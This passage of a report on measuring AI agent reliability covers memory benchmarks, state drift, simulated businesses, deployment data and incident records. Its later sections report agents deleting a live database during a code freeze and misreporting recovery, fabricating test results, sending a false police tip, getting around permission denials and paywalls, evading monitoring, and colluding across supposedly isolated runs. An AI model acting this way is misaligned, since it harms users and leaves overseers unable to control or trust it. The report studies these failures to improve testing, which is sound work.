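2. The agent keeps the memory it wrote, but a perfect search gives it every stored entry containing the right value or a competing one.
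3. The agent receives the original passages of conversation that state the right and competing values, bypassing its memory.

In the second and third conditions, nothing indicates which value is right, so the agent still has to tell them apart. If A₁, A₂ and A₃ are the accuracies under the three conditions, then:

retrieval error = A₂ − A₁

writing error = A₃ − A₂

use error = 1 − A₃

Suppose an agent scores 60%, but would score 85% without retrieval errors and 98% without writing errors as well. Retrieval accounts for 25 points of its errors, writing for 13 and use for 2, so its developer should work on the search first. Some memory systems have no search step because the software puts the whole memory in the prompt. In these systems, the researchers check whether the right value is still in the text. They count a writing error if it is missing and a reading error if it is there but the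 agent overlooked it.

In one example, a user's budget app works with ZephyrBank, while a friend's app works with StarlingBank. Six of seven memory systems led to the wrong answer, StarlingBank, when the question was about the user's app. Perfect search corrected three of these errors, but correcting the other three required the original conversation. One of those three systems, Mem0, had stored the sentence "It integrates with a banking service known as StarlingBank" without recording what "it" was. A pass-or-fail grade would not distinguish the three failures that need better search from the three that need better notes.

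The method probably understates use errors, because the second and third conditions also remove irrelevant entries that might distract the agent. With Mem0, the use error at session 50 was 2% when the agent saw only the relevant passages and 20% when the researchers mixed those passages into what it had retrieved. Some of the apparent retrieval error may therefore come from distraction.

### What a stronger model repairs

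A stronger model helped only with the stages it carried out itself. This is the share of unchanged facts that two models answered correctly at session 50:

| What the model works with | GPT-4o mini | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| The whole history in the prompt | 8% | 94% |
| A notebook that it writes itself | 19% | 87% |
| Search over the raw conversations | 58% | 62% |
| Latest session in full, older ones summarised | 7% | 2% |

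A better model can't use a passage that a separate index leaves out, but if the model keeps its own notebook, a better model improves both the writing and the reading of the notes. Both models failed under the strict word limit.

At this length, the simplest solution for a strong model is to keep the whole history in the prompt, though the model then has to read about 122,000 tokens for every reply. In tests with 200-session histories, GPT-6 Luna had the full history in its prompt and named the current value of a fact 83% of the time after 30 versions. However, it gave the correct number of versions only 6% of the time, down from 92% when there were six versions. A shop that gives a discount after ten orders should therefore use its database to count them.

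### Wrong replies that look complete

A customer is more likely to ask an agent to send something to her home than to recite her address, so Zhu and colleagues turned some of their questions into tasks, such as drafting an email to the user's current nutritionist. Accuracy was lower on these tasks than on the direct questions across the memory systems and settings tested. The tasks were answerable once the agent had the relevant passages, but an indirect request gives it less indication of what to search for.

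Most of the failed replies still looked complete. The agent left the name out, inserted a placeholder or used someone else's name, and it asked the user in only a minority of failures. An operator who reads the replies without knowing the right name could easily approve them. Direct questions produced a similar pattern, but they are weaker evidence than the tasks because the researchers had told the agent to reply with only a name or number, which discourages it from admitting doubt.

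### Acting on an old value when the new one is in view

An agent can also have the relevant fact in its context but act on an outdated or incomplete version of it. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls this state drift.

The researchers first looked for state drift in a version of an existing memory benchmark that always supplies the conversations containing the answer. DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed 36 of 306 questions. Model judges from two families agreed that 16 of the 36 failures were state drift, about 5% of all the questions. Human annotators checked a small sample of failures from several benchmarks and attributed fewer to state drift than the model judge did, so 5% is probably an upper estimate.

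Drift can occur without an outdated value. In one case, a user had mentioned three fish tanks, one of them only once and in passing. When asked how many tanks there were, including that one, the agent answered two.

Fan and colleagues then built StateMemBench, with 322 questions about conversations in which facts, rules and decisions change. A program computes the correct answer by replaying the changes, and also computes the answer a careless reader would give, such as an old address or a delivery fee based on it. With the whole conversation in its prompt, DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave the correct answer 15% of the time and the careless answer 64% of the time. StateMem, a memory system that marks replaced facts and flags anything that depends on them, raised the share of correct answers to 36%.

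These rates don't measure how often agents make such mistakes in ordinary use, because the researchers kept only scenarios in which at least one careless way of reading gives a wrong answer. They also turned off the models' written reasoning and used fairly small models. This may explain much of the contrast with AgingBench, where GPT-6 Luna usually found the current value in the full history. In both studies, agents had more trouble with values they had to work out from several changes.

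A simpler remedy worked better than StateMem. The researchers told the model to list each relevant value and its changes in order, then answer by fixed rules, such as preferring later values and recalculating anything derived from them. On a subset of 60 scenarios, this raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy with six memory systems from 2–33% to 68–75%. Part of the gain came from also giving the model the transcript. A control with the same transcript and a general instruction to extract relevant facts reached 43–57%.

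The paper argues that drift doesn't come from a lack of reasoning, because turning on the model's own reasoning didn't help in a separate test. But that test had only 50 questions, and the model answered 42 correctly without reasoning and 38 with it, a difference that chance could easily produce. Listing the changes before answering, which is also a form of reasoning, helped a great deal.

### A simulated year in business

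Two benchmarks have agents run a business for a simulated year. The year is one continuous run, but it is too long to fit in the agent's context, so the agent relies on summaries or notes, as it would across many sessions.

In *MerchantBench*, Shi, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave agents an online shop with 2,000 yuan in cash and a choice of nearly 99,000 products. Eight models each ran the shop three times in each of two scaffolds. The best combination of model and scaffold ended the year with average assets of about 59,000 yuan, or 27% of the average for three people with no experience in e-commerce. Six of the 16 combinations did worse than a simple program that followed fixed rules.

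The agents' saved notes show how one mistake can guide later decisions. Claude Opus 4.8 wrongly concluded that removing weak products would send more customers to the others. It acted on this conclusion for months, cutting its range from 47 products on day 54 to three on day 322. In another run, Qwen3.7-Max misremembered day 285 as the end of the year. With 83 days left, it stopped filling empty places in the shop, and it noticed the error only after day 285.

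These are individual cases, so they don't show how much of the gap between agents and people comes from memory. Some agents also became less active as the year went on, while the people kept working. On average, memory may have helped. Shops did 53% better in the scaffold with lasting memory than in the simpler one, though the scaffold with memory also added planning, code execution and reusable skills.

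*YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) has an agent run a startup while seeing only its last 20 turns and a scratchpad for notes. About a third of the clients are dishonest and offer attractive contracts that are almost impossible to finish on time. An agent that doesn't write down which clients cheated it will accept their work again. Scratchpad use was the strongest predictor of success, and failure to spot dishonest clients accounted for 47% of bankruptcies. Better models may also take better notes, so the correlation doesn't show that notes alone caused the success.

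### How far these results apply

The histories in AgingBench are unusually difficult tests of memory. Each changing fact has 24 versions in 50 sessions, far more than most customers' addresses would have, and each fixed fact has 12 similar facts about other people. In the 200-session tests, search over the raw conversations found the current value 96% of the time when there were ten versions and 53% when there were 20. One search returns about ten passages, so it starts to fail when there are more versions than it can return. This problem probably wouldn't affect Davis, whose address changed only once, but a bad summary could still cause an error.

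Generated histories have one advantage over real ones, which is that the right answer is known. Zhu and colleagues found possible faults in 3.7% of the questions they checked, a far lower share than in the airline tasks from τ-bench. But they have not compared their results with data from deployed agents, so the rate of decline per session can't be converted into a rate per month in a real shop.

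Memory designs also change quickly, and a developer could replace a poor summary with a notebook in a day. The results apply to particular versions of ten systems and to mostly small models, so the percentages may soon be out of date. The need to test an agent with the memory it has built up will probably last longer, because even the best designs must select what to save before it is clear what a customer will ask.

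### Resetting the agent

A team could avoid much of this by clearing the agent's memory after every session, which would make short tests from a fresh start relevant again. A shop may lose little by doing so, because the order database already holds each customer's address and the agent can look it up every time. Davis's parcel would then go to the wrong address only if the database were wrong. But a personal assistant that forgot its user's allergies after every session would be of little use, as would an agent that lost track of a project lasting several months.

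Saving checkpoints is a compromise in which the team keeps regular copies of the memory and restores an earlier one when something goes wrong. But the team has to notice the fault, which is hard when wrong replies look complete. Restoring a copy also removes everything the agent has learned since, so a copy from March would bring back Davis's old address. Nor can restoring a copy bring back a parcel that has already left. Rabanser and colleagues add that an agent's state includes its plans and inferences as well as its data, and they list what a checkpoint needs to contain as an open question.

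*Springdrift* (Brady, 2026) describes a system built for this kind of recovery. The system never overwrites a record, rebuilds the agent's current memory by replaying the records in order, and stores regular backups. Over 23 days with one operator, it recovered on its own from 714 model timeouts and several crashes of its component agents. These results are encouraging for crashes, but they don't show whether the system would recover from an outdated address, which doesn't cause a crash. When two saved facts conflict, Springdrift's routine clean-up keeps the one with the higher confidence score, which may not be the newer one. The full record would at least let an operator trace where the wrong address came from.

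A team can also use a checkpoint for testing, by copying the agent's memory at session 50 and running the same task eight times from that copy. This gives a proper pass^8 for the agent with that memory. But all eight runs share any fault in the memory, so a team looking for outdated addresses would do better to test many customers' records once each than a few records eight times.

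## What records of deployed agents show

Evidence about deployed agents comes mainly from usage data, surveys of developers and incident reports. Usage data show how long agents work and how often people step in, surveys show how companies build and check their agents, and incident reports show that a particular failure happened. These sources seldom show how often agents fail, because a failure rate requires the number of failures and the total number of runs. Failures are rarely identified in usage data, and incident reports don't include the number of successful runs.

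### How long agents work before someone steps in

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and on about a million tool calls by its customers' agents. A Claude Code session can contain many turns, and the researchers timed each one. A turn begins when the agent starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

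The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns each lasted over 45 minutes by early January 2026, up from under 25 minutes in the autumn. Later that month, this figure fell somewhat. The Princeton tests allow five minutes for an airline task and ten for a research question, so most real turns would fit inside a short benchmark run.

METR's time horizon, then nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, measures how long a task would take a person, not how long an agent works in one turn. An agent might do several hours of human work in one 45-minute turn, so the short turns don't show that agents fail at long tasks. Some turns also end early because the user has a correction or the agent has a question, and METR's tests include no such exchanges.

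Turns also build on one another. After the user reads the result and gives the next instruction, the agent continues with the files it has just changed. Anthropic later reported that people spend an average of 20 hours a week with Claude Code. A benchmark run that starts fresh is more like one turn of this work than a week of it.

Experienced users let the agent act without approval in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users, but they also interrupted it in about 9% of turns, compared with about 5%. They apparently check fewer individual actions and step in when something looks wrong. If interruptions were independent, a ten-turn session at the 9% rate would have a 61% chance of at least one.

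Users sometimes interrupt an agent that hasn't failed, though. About a third of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction, and 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In other cases the user already had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. Mistakes that users overlook also don't cause interruptions, so the true error rate could be higher or lower than 9%.

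Anthropic had Claude classify individual tool calls made by its customers' agents. About 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Only 0.8% of the actions looked irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, but the share of runs that include such an action could be much larger. If irreversible actions were spread evenly across calls, 8% of runs with ten tool calls would include at least one, as would a third of runs with 50. Anthropic couldn't link the calls into runs, so the actual spread is unknown from these data.

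### Two records that give a rate

Zhang examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe cases of misrepresented success in about 2% of them and severe evasion of monitoring in about 2%, though some sessions may have had both. For example, agents merged code into a project's main version without authorisation, or falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved it.

This is much closer to a failure rate than what most deployment records provide. With 8,600 sessions, chance would move a figure of 2% by only about 0.3 percentage points either way. But the sessions came from a public collection and from the traffic of Transluce, the research organisation where Zhang works, so they may not represent coding agents in general.

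*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, hugobowne's unofficial summary of Anthropic's report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, gives a much lower figure. It says Anthropic's monitoring found that the model circumvented restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions. A completion is one reply from the model, and a long session can have hundreds. At a rate of 0.01% per completion, about 2% of sessions with 200 completions would contain at least one case. The unit of counting could therefore explain the entire apparent 200-fold difference, but this doesn't show that the two studies agree, because they looked at different behaviour and different models.

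### What developers do about reliability

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues surveyed 306 practitioners between July and October 2025 and interviewed 20 teams for *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025). Their main results come from the interviews and the 86 survey responses about agents in production or pilot use.

The researchers conclude that reliability is the top challenge in developing agents. In the survey, 38% of respondents ranked "core technical performance" first, compared with 17% for compliance and 3% for governance. That category also includes robustness and the ability to handle more users, so the survey doesn't establish how many respondents meant reliability specifically. The interviews support the conclusion better. Teams described incomplete tests, more mistakes as tasks became complex, and trouble connecting agents to older systems.

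Of the 20 teams, 15 had no benchmark, so they couldn't have calculated pass^k. Some worked in regulated fields with no public data, and others built a different version of the agent for every client. One team's AI agent for insurance gets feedback only when a mistake causes a financial loss or delays a patient's approval.

Most teams have people check the work instead. Of the 31 people who answered the question, 74% relied on human review and 52% used a language model as a judge, often alongside a person. Because the sample is so small, the 95% interval for human review runs from 57% to 86%.

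Human review has errors of its own. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) compared reviewers' verdicts on live traffic with independently reviewed labels. For one agent, the smallest sample that fits all the published percentages is 78 conversations, in which the agent completed 26 tasks and failed 52. These counts follow from the percentages:

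| Reviewer | Completed tasks recognised, out of 26 | Failed tasks wrongly approved, out of 52 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 14 | 7 | 75.6% |
| Person alone | 19 | 18 | 67.9% |
| Person and model together | 20 | 8 | 82.1% |

A reviewer who marked every task as failed would have been right 66.7% of the time, almost as often as the person working alone. The combined review looks best, but its lead over the model is five conversations if the sample was this small, and the paper gives no significance test. The third column matters most for a shop, because a wrongly approved refund goes out to the customer.

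Pan and colleagues also found that teams limit what their agents can do. In the survey, 68% of deployed agents took no more than about ten steps before a person stepped in, and 47% took fewer than five, while τ-bench allows 30 steps. Of the 20 teams interviewed, 16 had their agents follow a workflow the developers had set in advance. One agent could read a company's live systems but not change them, and wrote bug reports for engineers. Others made changes in an isolated copy, where software checked the changes before they reached the real system. Just over half of the surveyed agents served the company's own employees, who can more easily spot and correct a mistake.

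These limits mostly reduce the severity of failures, which pass^k doesn't measure. The survey can't show how well the limits work, however, because it covered teams whose agents were in use and would mostly have missed teams that tried the same limits and gave up.

### The Replit database

In July 2025, a coding agent on Replit, a platform for building software, deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, records that the agent had repeatedly been told not to make changes. It also reportedly fabricated test results and data, and wrongly told its user, Jason Lemkin, that the deletion could not be undone. Lemkin recovered the data by hand, according to Fortune (2025).

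Pass^k would probably not have caught this. A tester would normally give the agent a practice database, restore it before each run and check whether the requested feature worked. If the agent deleted the database in one run, the grader might record a failure, but it would look like any other failed run. The false statement about recovery would not affect the grade, although a user who believed it might have given up on the data.

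An ordinary perturbation test would also miss this failure, because a code freeze changes the correct result to leaving the database alone. A tester could write a separate task that includes a freeze and check whether the agent changes the database. Whether eight runs would be enough to catch a violation depends on how often the agent breaks the freeze, which can't be estimated from this incident.

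Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company had automatically separated development databases from live ones and improved recovery, and that it was building a mode in which the agent can only plan. Replit could choose this remedy without knowing how often its agent ignores a freeze, because if the separation works, an agent that does so in development can't reach customers' data.

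### The false murder tip

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted an invented tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic was running an automated test in which the model made up tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carried them out, and one of the pages had a form for tips. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the website gave no description.

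Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports, from Anthropic's account, that the instructions forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms.

This run had no fixed task to repeat and no answer key to check it against. If the model's task was to fill in the form, a grader that checked only for a completed form would have passed the run, and eight such runs would have given a perfect pass^8. Rewording the request wouldn't have exposed the failure either. Catching it required a rule against false statements and a reader who checked the transcripts for violations.

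Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, ten weeks after the model had sent it, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Anthropic told the police on 7 October, as Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports. The police then found the tip in their records, marked as spam and never forwarded to investigators. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

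The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In others, Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, got around a restriction to reach data that required payment or an access token, or used link-shortening services to get around the limits of its web tool. Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact". It calls most of them persistence, meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task as given.

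An agent can raise its reliability score by persisting when it should stop. If one agent stops at a paywall and another gets past it, a grader that checks only for the data will fail the first and pass the second. Fault-injection tests have a similar weakness, because they reward agents that find another way when a tool refuses a request. Agents should do this after a server error, but not after being denied permission. A tester would need to include both kinds of refusal and fail any run in which the agent gets around a permission denial.

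### An incident that repeated runs did show

The UK's AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity challenge 43 times, with internet access on and the model's usual cyber safeguards off. In nine runs, the model acted outside the scope of the test and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

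Nine in 43 is 21%, with a 95% interval from 11% to 35%. At that rate, a tester who ran the challenge five times would have had a 69% chance of seeing at least one such run. Repetition is therefore a good way to find behaviour this common, provided that someone checks the transcripts for it as well as the grade. In this case the testing itself did the harm, and the institute no longer enables internet access by default in its cyber tests.

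### Agents that were not separate

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on cybersecurity tasks and meant to keep them isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them communicated anyway, and that about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

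The usual reliability formulas assume that runs are independent. If one agent finds a shortcut and tells 500 others, a tester may record 501 successes that all depend on one discovery. Some of the agents also risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. If one of them failed as a result, a grader that scores each run alone would count only the failure, even if the run helped a hundred others pass.

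Testing one agent at a time couldn't have revealed this, because an agent tested alone has no other agents to communicate with. METR found that the agents together reached milestones they couldn't have reached alone. A test for such behaviour has to run many agents at once and examine their communication.

The investigation also weakens the case for relying on transcripts. Agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, although only on a small scale. METR's staff had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable, so the exact figures are uncertain. The finding that a large number of agents communicated doesn't depend on those figures.

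Even a small error can spread from one run of an agent to others. If 50 copies of a shop's agent share a file of notes and one of them writes that the return period is 60 days when it is 30, all 50 may start accepting late returns. A test that gives each copy its own clean file would not detect this problem.

### One fault behind many failures

A common-cause failure can also make runs fail together without any contact between agents. Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models gained access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup error left them connected. All four incidents came from tests built by the same outside partner, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

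Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) traces the error to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its partner. The models involved included Mythos 5, an internal research model and an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Neither changing the model nor running each test more often would have removed the error.

Customers can have the same problem when a provider's service changes. Willison (2025) quotes a notice from Anthropic about a bug that affected the quality of some replies from Claude Haiku 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 between 26 August and 5 September 2025. A shop that had measured its agent's pass^8 on 20 August would have had no warning, because its prompts, tools and tests would not have changed. Every copy of its agent that used one of these models would have been exposed at once. The notice doesn't give the size of the effect, so the bug may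 have done little damage to any one shop.

A deliberate upgrade can have a similar effect. Pan and colleagues found that newer models can break an agent's workflow because developers have fitted the prompts and scaffold to the old model's behavior. For this reason, teams sometimes keep the old model running alongside the new one. Unlike a bug at the provider, an announced upgrade gives a team time to repeat its tests before switching.

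### Why ordinary use may go better than this

Incident records are a poor guide to how agents perform in everyday work. Newspapers report an invented murder tip but not the thousands of returns that agents process correctly. Several of the worst cases also occurred in cybersecurity tests with the safeguards off, which is not how most customers would have been using the models.

Failures can also go unrecorded because nobody notices them. The false tip sat unnoticed in a police spam folder, and a shop may never learn that its agent refunded the wrong amount if the customer doesn't complain. Public records probably overstate the share of dramatic failures and miss many that are minor or hard to spot.

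Deployed agents also have help that most benchmarks leave out, such as human review. Suppose an agent makes a mistake in 10% of runs and a person reviews every result before it takes effect. If the reviewer wrongly approves 35% of the mistakes, as the person working alone did in the study of business agents, errors reach the customer in 3.5% of runs. With the combined review, they would reach the customer in about 1.5%. Mistakes in another business might be easier or harder to spot, but even imperfect review can catch most of them.

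In Anthropic's data, 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on complex tasks, where human help would be most useful. Retries help only if someone notices the failure and the first attempt did no lasting damage.

Some agents may do better in use than in tests because they can ask questions. In Anthropic's data, Claude Code asks its user questions over twice as often on highly complex tasks as on very simple ones. A user who knows the project can answer, but a benchmark with no simulated user may fail the agent for stopping to ask.

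The most encouraging figures come from Anthropic's own staff. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Anthropic concludes that models can handle more independence than people give them. However, the figures don't compare the agent's performance in use with its performance in tests, and staff may have become better at choosing and describing tasks over those months. A direct comparison would require grading the same agent on the same kind of work in both settings.

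### Monitoring after release

A team can keep testing an agent after release, search its logs, report incidents and release changes to a few users first. Each covers something that testing before release can't, but there is little direct evidence of how much they reduce failures.

The simplest way to catch a change on the provider's side is to repeat the same tests on a schedule. A weekly test would have run at least once during the 11 days of the Claude bug, while a monthly test would have had roughly a one-in-three chance of running in that period. Detecting a fall in the success rate from 90% to 80% can take up to about 200 runs each time, so a weekly test with only a handful of runs would catch only a severe fault. It would also miss any failure that its tasks cannot trigger.

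Searching logs can find failures that nobody had thought to test for, if the search includes the logs that recorded them. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts from cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have had internet access, and found three incidents. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, it came across another set in which Claude had internet access and found a fourth incident, which had happened about seven months earlier. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. Anthropic reports that this search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

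The wider search is good evidence that a scan can recognise such incidents once it includes them, but weaker evidence that none remain, because the four it found were cases the company already knew how to look for. Neither search prevented any harm. By the time Anthropic published the October report, it had switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches this kind of behaviour.

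Incident reports can help other companies avoid the same fault. According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones, ideally with independent researchers. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour in its models. Replit's separate databases and the AI Security Institute's change to internet access are signs that incidents lead to repairs. Nobody has published counts from before and after these changes, so their effect on the number of failures is unknown.

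Many teams already release agents in stages. Those that Pan and colleagues interviewed often start with their own employees, where mistakes do less harm and an expert is at hand. The interviews don't show how well this works, but it should work best against faults that affect every run. If an update makes the shop's agent reject all returns, the first few employees who try it will notice. A small trial will probably miss a failure that happens once in several thousand runs.

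A shop could learn more from a staged release by sending a random tenth of its requests to the new version and the rest to the old one. People would then check a random sample of results from each version, including results that looked fine. This would give the shop the number of failures and the number of runs for each version on real customer requests.
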